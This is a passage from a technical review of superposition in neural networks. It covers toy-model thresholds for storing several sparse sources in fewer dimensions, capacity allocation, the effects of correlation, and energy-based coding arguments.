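Some of the difference comes from holding the lengths and biases fixed. If the two opposite directions can have any common length, the threshold at equal importance rises from 4/7 (about 0.571) to 0.582. A small positive bias lowers the loss of the shared code slightly further, because both readings are too low whenever both sources are active. Sharing therefore gives the lower loss over a slightly wider range than the 4/7 threshold implies.

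In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath solved the two-source model exactly with all biases set to zero. He found that the weights can move smoothly from dropping a source to storing the two as opposites, which explains the blur. He also found a fourth kind of solution, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When both sources are important and often active, both weights can be close to $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the neuron carries a multiple of $x_1 + x_2$ and both outputs equal the average of the two sources. At equal importance, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one source and using the best bias for it. So in the full model, which has biases, a neuron can mix two dense sources with no more loss than if it dropped one, even though the readout recovers neither.

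The threshold also depends on what values the sources take. Shi and colleagues work through the same example with sources that are either 0 or 1. At equal importance, storing the two sources as opposites gives an expected loss of 2p², because the readout misses both when they occur together. Dropping one gives an expected loss of p if its output is set to zero, which makes the threshold 1/2. If its output is set to the source's average value, the loss is p − p² and the threshold falls to 1/3. Sources with graded values share more readily because, when both are active, each reading is too low by only the smaller of the two values.

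Shi and colleagues use the example to show how much the readout matters. The best linear readout of the shared neuron leaves half of each source's variance unexplained, however sparse the sources are. With a ReLU, the unexplained share is p/(1 − p), which approaches zero as the sources become rarer.

Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who repeated the experiments for another comment on the paper, reported that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Shi and colleagues also describe a model with a quadratic output, by Scherlis and others, in which sharing depends on kurtosis, a measure of how often a variable takes extreme values. In that model, sources of intermediate importance can share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a normal distribution. Sources that are uniform when active meet this condition when p is below about 0.41. Sparsity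 favours sharing in both the quadratic and ReLU models, but neither gives a threshold for an arbitrary network.

### From five sources to 400

The same pattern appears with more sources and neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two neurons on five sources of different importance. When the sources were dense, the network represented only the two most important, in directions at right angles. At p = 0.2, it represented the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. At p = 0.1, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

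They then trained networks with 20 sources and five neurons, making each source 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network represented only the five most important sources at every level of sparsity. The ReLU network did the same when every source was always active. As sources became active less often, it represented more of them. The less important sources shared dimensions first, while the most important kept their own, but eventually all sources shared. Networks with 80 sources, 20 neurons and an importance factor of 0.9 showed a similar pattern.

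"Toy Models of Superposition" studies sharing without differences in importance, using networks with 400 equally important sources and 30 neurons. The length of a source's direction is close to one if the network represents the source and close to zero if it drops it, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the represented sources. Dividing 30 by that count gives the number of dimensions per source. As p, the probability that a source is active, fell, this number stayed near 1 over a wide range of p and then near 1/2 over another. At 1/2, the represented sources had formed pairs with opposite directions, so the network represented about 60 of the 400.

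For a single source, Elhage and colleagues define the share of a dimension that it occupies as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length one and the sum includes source i itself. A source at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$ when the network represents it. Each member of an opposite pair has $D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2$. In the trained networks, the values clustered at a few fractions that correspond to regular arrangements.

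| Arrangement | Sources | Dimensions | Share per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

These arrangements resemble solutions to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how charges that repel each other settle on a sphere. If the represented directions all have length one and there is no bias, minimising the loss on inputs with one active source is a version of that problem in which two directions repel each other only when their dot product is positive.

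Larger arrangements often split into small blocks at right angles to each other. For example, five sources in three dimensions can form a triangle in one plane and an opposite pair perpendicular to it. Their shares add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, so they use all three dimensions fully. Sources in different blocks never interfere, which limits the errors that can build up when several sources are active.

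Elhage and colleagues warn that this geometry may be partly peculiar to their model, and a small calculation supports the warning. They suggest that an equilateral triangle is the best way to store three equally important, equally sparse sources in two dimensions. An alternative is to store two sources as an opposite pair and give the third its own dimension. With zero bias and directions of length one, the triangle has a loss of p²(3 + p)/8 for sources that are uniform when active, and the alternative has a loss of p²/3, which is always lower. For sources that are either 0 or 1, the losses are 3p²(1 + p)/2 and 2p², so the triangle is better when p is below 1/3. Adjusting the lengths and biases doesn't reverse either result for very sparse sources, because its effect on the loss shrinks faster than p². So even with the number of neurons fixed, the best arrangement depends on which values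 the sources take when active. This may be one reason opposite pairs were so common in the experiments, which used uniform values.

The arrangement also responds to differences in frequency. With five sources in two dimensions and p = 0.05, making one source more frequent pushed the other four directions away from it. When one source became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed from a pentagon to two opposite pairs, and the network dropped the rare source. (The same paper shows that correlations between sources also change the arrangement.)

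Training does not always find the best arrangement. In the two-dimensional experiments, networks often got stuck in a geometry with a higher loss than another, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the best result. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a more serious problem. Its experiments used 20 dimensions, one to eight times as many sources, and seven levels of sparsity. With 20 sources in 20 dimensions, each source can have its own dimension, yet in the first run about 8% of sources appeared to share at p = 0.05 and 82% at p = 0.01, because the networks had not trained for long enough. Very sparse sources give the network few examples to learn from, so unfinished training can look like superposition. The study also found that sharing becomes dominant at higher values of p when there are more sources per dimension.

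### How many sparse sources fit

At most n directions can be at right angles to each other in n dimensions, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, which is 0.03 for 1,000 neurons. Among a million random unit vectors in that space, the largest dot product between any two is a little over 0.2.

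Interference from several active sources adds up, so a readout can fail even when the overlap between each pair is small. If $a$ sources are active, each with the value 1, their contributions to another source's reading have random signs and partly cancel. The typical interference with $n$ neurons is therefore about $\sqrt{a/n}$. With 1,000 neurons, ten active sources produce noise of about 0.1 and a hundred produce about 0.32. Noise of this size has little effect on detecting whether a source is present, but it limits how precisely a readout can measure the source's value.

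A useful readout has to keep the noise low for all k sources at once. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, works out how many neurons are enough. If the directions are random and no source's value exceeds 1 in size, the error from interference stays below ε for every source with probability at least 1 − δ when

$$n \geq \frac{2a}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

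For a million sources, 20 of them active, an error below 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 3,060 neurons. A billion sources would need about 4,160, but doubling the number of active sources doubles the number of neurons. The formula is conservative. In simulations with up to 4,096 sources and 512 dimensions, Vompa found that a normal approximation predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare.

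This guarantee holds for typical inputs, where the set of active sources is chosen without regard to the directions. Guaranteeing accuracy for every set is much harder. For any given source, some set of $a$ others all have products of the same sign with it, so their interference grows like $a$ instead of $\sqrt{a}$. To keep $a/\sqrt{n}$ below a fixed error, the number of neurons must grow in proportion to $a^2$. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that no choice of directions avoids this quadratic growth, even when the readout uses different directions from the code. They show that any low-rank matrix of readouts must have many large off-diagonal entries, and that enough of these affect a single source for their interference to add up.

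A more powerful readout needs fewer neurons. One such readout comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Of all the source values that would produce the observed activity, it picks those with the smallest total absolute value. For suitable directions, this exactly recovers every input with at most *a* active sources.

| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Neurons needed, up to a constant |
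|---|---|---|
| Linear | Typical sets of a active sources | a log k |
| Linear | Every set of a active sources | Nearly a² log k |
| Compressed sensing | Every set of a active sources | a log(k/a) |

Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and an activation function to the linear readout does not help much in the worst case. This is consistent with the two-source example, where the ReLU made sharing worthwhile by removing errors on the most common inputs, those with a single active source. It did nothing for the rare inputs with both sources active, and a worst-case guarantee gives those inputs the same weight as any other.

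Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same gap for the readout in the toy model. They study when $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$ is positive for exactly the active sources, with every source either 0 or 1. For random inputs and well-spread directions, the readout works with on the order of $n/\log k$ active sources, but in the worst case with only about $\sqrt{n}$. The bias in their proof sets the cut-off roughly halfway between the readings of silent and active sources, which explains why the trained networks learn negative biases.

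One of their examples has 50 sources in 25 dimensions, and the product of any two different directions is +1/7 or −1/7. If three sources are active, a silent source reads at most 3/7 and an active source at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a cut-off between them always works. With four active sources, a silent source can reach 4/7 and an active source can fall to 1 − 3/7 = 4/7. No cut-off separates these values, so the guarantee holds only for up to three active sources. Ivanitskiy and colleagues nevertheless show an input with six active sources that the same network reads correctly, because the interference partly cancels.

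These limits bear on the toy model because its readout is weaker than a compressed-sensing algorithm. Elhage and colleagues prove that if the toy model recovers its sparse inputs accurately enough, and W roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, then n must be at least proportional to a log(k/a). In their data, the average number of active sources is pk, so it grows with the number of sources. Substituting pk for a turns the condition into

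$$\frac{k}{n} \lesssim \frac{1}{p \ln(1/p)}$$

up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, this allows about 4 sources per neuron at p = 0.1, 22 at p = 0.01 and 145 at p = 0.001. Exponentially many sources fit only if the number active at once stays fixed while the total grows. At a fixed p, the number of sources that fit grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

### Partial and full representation

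These limits describe codes that represent every source, but a trained network can also leave some out. Earlier theories of large toy models assumed that every source gets a direction. Guo and colleagues tested this assumption in the same model, using 10,000 equally important and equally frequent sources, with an average of 50 active at once, and varying the number of neurons.

With few neurons, the sources split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished the groups. Sources in one group had direction vectors of similar, substantial length, and sources in the other had vectors of almost zero length. Adding neurons moved more sources into the first group until the network represented all 10,000. The network always represented more sources than it had neurons, so superposition was present even when the network did not represent most of them.

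The number of neurons at which full representation begins follows from the same comparison as in the two-source example. Dropping a source costs about p times its average squared value when active, however many neurons there are. Representing it costs an amount that grows roughly with p²k/n, because interference increases with the number of active sources and decreases with the number of neurons. The two costs balance when n is of the order of

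$$pk\,\ln\frac{1}{p},$$

which has the same form as the compressed-sensing limit. For 10,000 sources with 50 active, this is about 265 neurons times a constant. Below this number, dropped sources cause most of the loss, and extra neurons help only slowly. Above it, interference causes most of the loss, which then falls in proportion to 1/n. Training runs at many levels of sparsity matched the predicted growth of the critical number.

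The two-source diagram shows sharp phase changes. In a large network, each source is still either in the code or almost absent from it, but the fraction of sources in the code rises smoothly to one. The theory treats interference as normally distributed noise, so it ignores pairs, triangles and other regular arrangements. It still predicts the number of represented sources and the loss well, which suggests that the exact geometry matters less in large networks than in small ones. When some sources are more frequent than others, the network represents the rarest ones last and needs more neurons to represent them all.

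## Which sources keep a neuron to themselves when there are too few?

Rare sources come last because a network gains less by representing them. Differences in importance have a similar effect. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat both as a problem of dividing n dimensions among the sources. Each source receives a capacity $C_i$, which, as Shi and colleagues point out, equals the share of a dimension $D_i$ that Elhage and colleagues measured. The capacities never add up to more than n. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) replicated the toy model and found that the capacities added up to n in networks that represented 16 or 17 sources in five dimensions and 41 to 46 in twenty.

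A source with capacity 1 has a dimension to itself but not necessarily a neuron, because rotating the code leaves every capacity unchanged.

### Dividing the budget

Suppose that giving a source more capacity never raises the loss. The best division then uses the whole budget. Call the fall in loss from giving a source a little more capacity its marginal benefit. In the best division, all sources with a capacity between 0 and 1 have the same marginal benefit, because otherwise the network could lower its loss by moving capacity from a source with a lower marginal benefit to one with a higher one. A source can have a higher marginal benefit than these only if it already has a full dimension, which is a capacity of 1, and a lower one only if it has a capacity of 0.

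Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each added unit of capacity helped a source more than the last, it would always be better to move capacity from one source to another, until each had a full dimension or none.

Scherlis and colleagues calculate the division for a network that has to output $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of source i. Each of the n neurons squares a weighted sum of the sources, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a bias. The sources are independent, with mean zero and variance one. With the best bias, the average squared error is

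$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 - v_i\big)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2,$$

where κ is the kurtosis, here the average of $x_i^4$. The first term is the error in each source's own contribution. The second comes from products such as $x_1x_2$, which appear in the network's output when two directions overlap but have no place in the correct output. A sparse source with variance one is usually zero and occasionally very large, so its kurtosis is high and the first term matters more. The network then does better to accept some overlap and represent more sources.

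When each direction has its best length for a given capacity,

$$\frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{C_i} = \frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{(\kappa-3)\,C_i + 2},$$

and the marginal benefit is twice the square of this ratio. For κ above 3, the ratio falls as capacity grows, from $(\kappa-1)v_i/2$ at capacity 0 to $v_i$ at capacity 1. All sharing sources have the same ratio, λ, which acts as the price of capacity. Its value is whatever makes the capacities add up to n.

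| Importance of the source | Capacity |
|---|---|
| At most 2λ/(κ − 1) | None |
| Between 2λ/(κ − 1) and λ | Part of a dimension |
| At least λ | A full dimension |

Sources that share can therefore differ in importance by a factor of up to (κ − 1)/2, which equals 1 at κ = 3. When κ is 3 or less, the n most important sources each get their own dimension and the network ignores the rest. If active sources take values spread evenly around zero, κ is 9/(5p), so sharing is possible when p is below 0.6. For sources that are never negative, p must be below about 0.41.

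### Three sources in two dimensions

Take three such sources with p = 0.2, which gives κ = 9. The first has importance V and the other two have importance 1. As long as all three share, the formulas give

$$C_1 = \frac{3V}{2 + V} - \frac{1}{3},$$

and the other two sources split the rest equally.

| V | Capacity of the first source | Capacity of each other source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 0 | 1 |
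| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 1.6 or more | 1 | 0.5 |

For any κ above 3, the network ignores the first source when V is at most 2/(κ − 1) and gives it a full dimension when V is at least 2(κ − 1)/(κ + 1). As the sources become sparser, the lower limit falls toward zero and the upper limit rises toward 2, so the first source always gets its own dimension if it is twice as important as the other two.

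At V = 1, the best allocation depends on the kurtosis κ. Sharing equally among three sources gives a loss of 3(κ − 1)/κ. Giving one source its own dimension and letting the other two share gives 4(κ − 1)/(κ + 1), and dropping a source gives κ − 1. At κ = 9 these losses are 2.7, 3.2 and 8. At κ = 3 all three equal 2, and below that dropping a source gives the smallest loss.

The exact limits depend on the model. Scherlis and colleagues trained both their own network and the storage model of Elhage and colleagues with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU). Their own network gave the same general pattern with all three. In the storage model, many sources had a capacity close to 1/2, the value for opposite pairs. With six sources in three dimensions, but not in five, a source could share even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other.

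A likely reason is that six sources fit exactly into three dimensions as three opposite pairs. If the important source had a dimension to itself, the other five would have to share two, and at least some of them would overlap positively. With five dimensions, two of the less important sources can share one as an opposite pair, which leaves a dimension for each of the other four, including the important one.

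The quadratic model also gives equally important sources equal capacities, n/k each, when κ is above 3. The large ReLU networks of Guo and colleagues instead dropped some of their identical sources, which suggests that a very small share of capacity brings little benefit in those networks. As Zhao describes, sources that are dense or important, or that need a low error, tend to get cleaner directions, while the rest are packed together. This general tendency is more robust than either set of limits.

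### Sources that often occur together

So far the sources have been independent. To see the effect of dependence, take the example with two equally important sources and one neuron. Let each source be active with probability p and both with probability q, and let active values be uniform between 0 and 1. Storing the sources in opposite directions causes errors only when both are active, so the loss is q/3. The neuron can instead store a multiple of their sum. Both outputs then equal the average of the two values, and the loss is p/3 − q/4.

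| The two sources occur | Opposite directions | Same direction | Drop one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | p/3 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Independently | p²/3 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Always together | p/3 | p/12 | p/3 − p²/4 |

Storing two sources in opposite directions works better than storing them in the same direction when q is below 4p/7, that is, when the second source is active in fewer than four of every seven cases where the first is active. Positively correlated sources have q above p², so storing their sum always works better than dropping one of them.

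Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of correlation in small networks. In a correlated set, all sources switched on and off together, but their values when active were independent. In an anticorrelated set, only one source could be active at a time. With two pairs of sources and two neurons, the networks put anticorrelated sources in opposite directions. They put correlated sources at right angles, so each source shared a dimension with one from the other pair. In a larger network with two correlated sets of ten sources and ten neurons, the directions within each set were also nearly at right angles, and almost all the interference was between sets.

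Three correlated pairs do not fit into two dimensions this way. When the sources were very sparse, the network arranged all six in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the sources became more frequent, the pairs merged, each into a single direction that carried only the pair's sum. The first pair merged at a p of roughly 0.05 to 0.15, and all three had merged by about 0.25. A merged pair can look like one source because the network no longer represents the difference between the two.

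Correlations between inputs also make it less arbitrary which sources overlap. Without them, it is largely a matter of chance. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tabulated the similarities between class directions in each of ten training runs, then correlated the tables across runs. For six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between tables was 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 when inputs were correlated in pairs and 0.92 when correlations extended across all inputs. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the corresponding values were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.

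### When interference helps

If two sources always have the same value x, one neuron can store both with weights of $1/\sqrt{2}$. Each output then receives x/2 from its own source and x/2 from the other. The half from the other source is interference, but the output needs it to equal x. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls this constructive interference. More generally, if the data for k sources vary in only n dimensions, a linear network with n neurons can recover all of them exactly, with interference supplying the part of each value that the source's own contribution leaves out.

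Using the correlations also requires smaller weights. The squared weights add up to only n, whereas filtering out interference with a ReLU requires directions of length about one, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of represented sources. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours using the correlations. Having very few neurons also favours it.

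Prieto and colleagues tested this on text. They trained a ReLU autoencoder to compress and restore a list of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. With 200 neurons, related words formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 neurons, but adding weight decay brought them back. The months formed a circle that reflected which months appear together in text. A purely linear readout explained 98% of their variance, although no two months had directions at right angles. "December" helped the network restore "Christmas" when both appeared. When a passage mentioned every month, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

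Words related to the Beatles show the benefit of context most clearly. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames reasonably well in real passages, explaining more than half of their variance, but hardly at all when given one of these words alone. Context improved the reading of "Beatles" in 81% of the test passages that contained it. The ReLU and a negative bias still mattered, because they kept the network from outputting "Beatles" whenever similar words appeared without it. In one network with 800 neurons, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words moderately well, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout.

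Elhage and colleagues found right angles instead, but they used different data. Their correlated sources still varied independently in strength, so merging them lost a lot of information, whereas in text a few dimensions capture much of the variation. The arrangement of directions also depends on the number of neurons. When Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 12 sources with circular correlations, the directions formed a circle with fewer than 6 neurons, opposite pairs with 6 to 10, and right angles with 12.

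However, a circle or map of directions does not by itself show that sources share dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict where one American city lies relative to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were correlated. The cities' representations formed a map. Keeping only the two directions for the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%. The network had learned the two coordinates as sources, each with many possible values, rather than a thousand overlapping city sources.

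### Sources that never occur together

Mutually exclusive sources, such as the possible answers to one question, are the easiest to combine. Two of them fit on one neuron without error, as the first row of the table above shows. The 120-degree code fits three in two dimensions without error, whatever the value of the active source. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a toy model with several groups of sources, where only one source from each group can be active at a time and sources share dimensions within their group. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of a coin toss and a hand game with three options. The options in the game interfere with one another, and so do the two sides of the coin, but the game and the coin do not interfere. All five sources fit in three dimensions.

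When neurons are plentiful, the energy account gives the opposite result for the same kind of source. Whittington and colleagues prove a separate theorem for k equally likely categories, exactly one of which is active at a time. The conditions on the data and the readout are the same as in Theorem 2, except that categories replace independent sources and the readout has no offset. Under these conditions, each neuron responds to at most one category in every lowest-energy code with nonnegative activity.

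In this proof, which does not involve a baseline, each category produces one list of activities, and the readout has to tell these lists apart. If two lists of unit length are at right angles, the squared weights needed to recover the two categories add up to 2. The total rises to 2.7 at 60 degrees and 8 at 30 degrees. If the weights were limited, the network would have to increase its activity instead. Lists of equal length at right angles therefore use the least energy, and nonnegative lists can be at right angles only if no neuron is active in both.

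Unlike the corrected Theorem 2, this theorem also does not need to assume that activity is a linear function of the sources. With only k possible inputs, any code is a list of k activity patterns, so the theorem already covers the rectified pairs that were counterexamples to the original Theorem 2. Whittington and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten middle neurons on six categories. It separated the categories with either the energy constraints or a sparsity penalty, although the sparsity penalty had failed to separate independent sources.

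The theorem's linear readout requires at least k neurons, or k − 1 with an offset. A readout that ends in a ReLU needs far fewer, because it only has to separate each category's activity pattern from the others. This is easy with exclusive sources because they produce few patterns. Twelve exclusive on/off sources have 13 states, including the one where all are off, compared with 4,096 for twelve independent sources.

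Two neurons are in fact enough for any number k of exclusive on/off sources, if their activities may go negative. Spread the directions evenly around a circle, and choose a bias that sets the reading of each active source's neighbours to exactly zero. For k of at least four, every reading is correct if the directions have a squared length of

$$\frac{1}{1 - \cos(2\pi/k)}.$$

This value is 1 for four sources, 2 for six, 7.5 for twelve and about 507 for a hundred, compared with 1 when each source has its own dimension. Sharing therefore causes no errors, but it requires larger activities and readout weights, for the same reason as in the category theorem. A network with spare neurons can avoid this increase by separating the sources. Without spare neurons, it can still represent every source by using the larger activities and weights.

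### Holding several words at once

Whether a source has a neuron to itself can depend on whether the task requires the network to represent several sources at once. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) describes a recurrent network that learned units for single letters and words when it had to remember several words at once. The more words it had to remember, the more such units it learned. (In this paper, "superposition" means that several patterns are active in the same units at once, not that sources outnumber dimensions.) With one word at a time, each unit responded to many words, according to the University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014). Such a code identifies a single word, but the blend of several words' patterns is often ambiguous.

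*Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) followed up this work with a network of 200 hidden units that had to repeat lists of up to nine words in order. Each word combined one of ten opening letters, one of ten vowels and one of ten endings, for 1,000 possible words. The researchers trained the network on either 30 or 300 of these words, presented in lists or singly.

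Of the four conditions, only lists from the larger vocabulary produced selective units, and five repetitions gave the same result. In the main run, 14 of the 30 letters had a unit whose activity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at least 0.5 higher for every word with that letter than for any word without it. Removing one selective unit made the network fail on about a quarter of the words containing that unit's letter and on almost none of the others. The same network could also repeat lists of words it had never seen, while the one trained on lists from 30 words could not.

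Holding several words at once was therefore not enough to produce selective units. Bowers and colleagues suggest that with 30 words the network could resolve an ambiguous blend by guessing the most likely familiar words, and that 300 words allowed too many combinations for this to work. The range of combinations plays a similar role in the energy account, but for a different reason. It is less clear whether the network was short of neurons. It had 200 units for 30 letters, but repeating nine words in order requires tracking 270 combinations of letter and position.

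## What does the energy account predict once sources outnumber neurons?

The energy theorems that require exact recovery make no prediction when sources outnumber neurons, because no code meets their conditions. The outputs of a linear readout from n neurons span at most n dimensions, whether or not the neurons are linear, so the readout cannot exactly recover k freely varying sources, which fill k dimensions, when k is greater than n.

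One theorem in *Convex Efficient Coding* allows errors by replacing exact recovery with a penalty on squared error, but it still assumes more neurons than sources. Dropping that assumption is difficult partly because a cap on the number of neurons makes the problem non-convex. With unlimited neurons, the problem is convex when written in terms of the similarities between activity patterns, so any code that small changes cannot improve is the best code overall. The paper's workaround for the cap applies only if the best code with unlimited neurons uses few enough to fit under it, and a code with single-source neurons for every source needs too many.

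Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, cover a shortage of neurons, though without an energy cost. They study networks that classify inputs, where the probability of each label depends on weighted sums of the sources. A network has enough neurons if it has one for each independent sum that affects the labels, which may be fewer than one per source. They prove that with enough neurons, the part of the activity that the readout uses is a linear function of the sources. With fewer, the best code is generally nonlinear. They tested this with eight such sums and between two and ten neurons. With fewer than eight neurons, a nonlinear encoder matched the true label probabilities better than a linear one for all three kinds of source they tried. With eight or more, both matched almost perfectly.

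None of these papers works out how an energy penalty affects a network with fewer neurons than sources. The four calculations below are original, and each changes a different part of the theorems' set-up.

### A linear readout with errors

The first calculation keeps the linear readout but lets it make mistakes. The sources are independent, with mean zero, variance σ² and a range from −a to a, as in the theorems of Whittington and colleagues. The network minimises

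$$\sum_i \mathrm{E}\big[(s_i - \hat{s}_i)^2\big] + \alpha\,\mathrm{E}\lVert z\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert W\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat{s}_i$ is the readout of source i, z is the nonnegative activity, W holds the readout weights, and α and β set the prices of activity and of those weights.

Errors alone do not determine the code. As in the toy model without a ReLU, the best output encodes the sources' position along n directions and discards the rest, and the total error is (k − n)σ² whichever directions are chosen. The code can therefore drop k − n sources, or it can be the 120-degree code shortened to squared lengths of 2/3.

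Energy breaks the tie. A neuron with weights $M_{ji}$ needs a baseline of $a\sum_i |M_{ji}|$, so its energy is

$$\sigma^2 \sum_i M_{ji}^2 + a^2\Big(\sum_i |M_{ji}|\Big)^2 \;\geq\; (\sigma^2 + a^2)\sum_i M_{ji}^2 ,$$

with equality only if at most one weight is nonzero. For a given total of squared readout weights, the right-hand side is lowest when the n directions are orthogonal and equally strong. A code in which each neuron follows a different source has both properties and also reaches equality. The best code therefore gives n sources a neuron each and drops the others. Which sources it keeps is arbitrary, unless some matter more than others.

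For three sources uniform between −1 and 1, the two-neuron code that keeps two sources uses an energy of 8/3. The shortened 120-degree code has the same error and the same squared readout weights, but uses 16/3 even when rotated to the angle that minimizes its energy.

This result does not depend on the energy penalty being tiny. Suppose the readout reports a kept source at a fraction r of its true size. This lowers the error by σ²(2r − r²), and the smallest combined penalty on activity and readout weights is $2r\sqrt{\alpha\beta(\sigma^2 + a^2)}$. Some r above zero reduces the total of error and penalty whenever αβ(σ² + a²) is below σ⁴. Below that threshold the network keeps n sources, but the best r falls steadily from 1 to zero as α and β rise. Above it the network is silent, and sources do not share neurons at any values of α and β.

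Sparsity does not change this either. If each source is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, the variance and the baselines change, but a neuron that mixes sources still uses more energy than the bound. So with a linear readout, the energy account predicts single-source neurons and dropped sources however rarely the sources are nonzero.

The shortage of neurons also rules out the counterexample to the original version of Theorem 2. Rectified pairs avoided baselines by using four neurons for two sources, which let the neurons respond nonlinearly in ways that the readout ignored. When a network reports n directions with n neurons, each output can come from only one pattern of activity, so the neurons lose that freedom. If the energy penalty is small enough that the network keeps its error at the minimum, every neuron's activity must be a weighted sum of the sources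 plus a constant. The theorem's extra assumption of linear activity then follows from the shortage.

Zhou and Klindt prove a similar result for networks with exactly as many neurons as sources. Their sources are nonnegative and follow an exponential distribution for each label. Among the networks that classify best, those with the lowest activity energy and no negative activity have exactly one source per neuron. In their simulations, ReLU networks slowly arrived at this code. Linear networks and ReLU networks whose sources were points on a sphere recovered the same information, but their neurons still mixed sources. The theorem does not cover sources on a sphere.

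They found that a short network needs a nonlinear code, whereas the calculation above gives a linear one, because the two measure error differently. The calculation uses squared error and a linear readout, so the best output is the nearest point in an n-dimensional space, and the map to that point is linear. Their networks turn the readout into probabilities and minimise cross-entropy, which penalises assigning low probability to the correct label. A nonlinear code can reduce that penalty further than a linear one can.

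Another of their experiments shows how much of the predicted loss comes from the readout. They made the labels depend on sparse sources only through a smaller number of weighted sums, so the network learned a mixed code with fewer dimensions than sources. An ordinary linear readout explained a share of the sources' variance close to the calculated n/k, the number of dimensions divided by the number of sources. A nonlinear readout, which used the sparsest explanation of the same activity, recovered the sources almost perfectly. A mixed code can therefore keep sources that a linear readout would miss, which is a reason to consider sharing once the readout is nonlinear. Because the labels imposed the mixing, the experiment does not show that a network would learn such a code without being forced to.

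### Two sources added in one neuron

The next calculation asks how much energy sharing costs when sources are sparse. Two independent sources are each active with probability p and uniform between 0 and 1 when active. Two separate neurons use p/3 each. One neuron that carries the sum uses

$$\mathrm{E}[(x_1 + x_2)^2] = \frac{2p}{3} + 2\,\mathrm{E}[x_1]\,\mathrm{E}[x_2] = \frac{2p}{3} + \frac{p^2}{2} .$$

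The extra energy is p²/2, which is 3p/4 of the energy used by separate neurons: 37.5% at p = 0.5, 7.5% at p = 0.1 and 0.75% at p = 0.01. The p²/2 is the $2b_1b_2$ in the argument by Dorrell and colleagues, with baselines of p/2. Sparse sources have an average close to their minimum of zero, so they need almost no baseline, and separating them saves almost no energy.

The extra energy used by sharing a neuron grows with the number of sources. For m sources in one neuron, it is (m − 1) × 3p/4 of the energy they would use in separate neurons. At p = 0.01, eleven sources add 7.5%, and about 134 sources double the energy, with 1.3 of them active on average. The extra energy therefore depends on how many of a neuron's sources are active together, and it can be large even at small p if the neuron carries enough sources.

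Sharing neurons can use little energy, but it is useful only if the network can recover the individual sources. One neuron carrying the sum of two sources gives the same error as dropping one of them. More generally, if all weights are nonnegative, the dot product of two source directions is zero when they use entirely different neurons and positive otherwise. Once there are more sources than neurons, some sources must share neurons, so some interference is positive, and a ReLU needs a negative bias or a negative readout weight to remove it.

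Shi and colleagues describe a neuroscience model in which each neuron averages several variables with nonnegative weights, and noise is added to its activity. This mixing harmed recovery of the variables more than halving the neurons' gain did, or doubling their Fano factor (the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by its mean). The toy models of superposition avoid much of the damage by using a threshold, which works best when few sources are active.

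When sources share neurons, the network can then keep them distinguishable by giving one of the sources a negative weight or by spreading each source over several neurons.

### Opposites on a baseline

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, one neuron can store two sparse sources as $x_1 - x_2$. If activity cannot be negative, the neuron needs a baseline of 1 to represent the case where only the second source is active at full strength. Its activity is then

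$$h = 1 + x_1 - x_2 ,$$

and the readouts ReLU(h − 1) and ReLU(1 − h) have the same errors as before. The neuron's energy, however, is 1 + 2p/3 − p²/2. A neuron that follows only the first source uses p/3.

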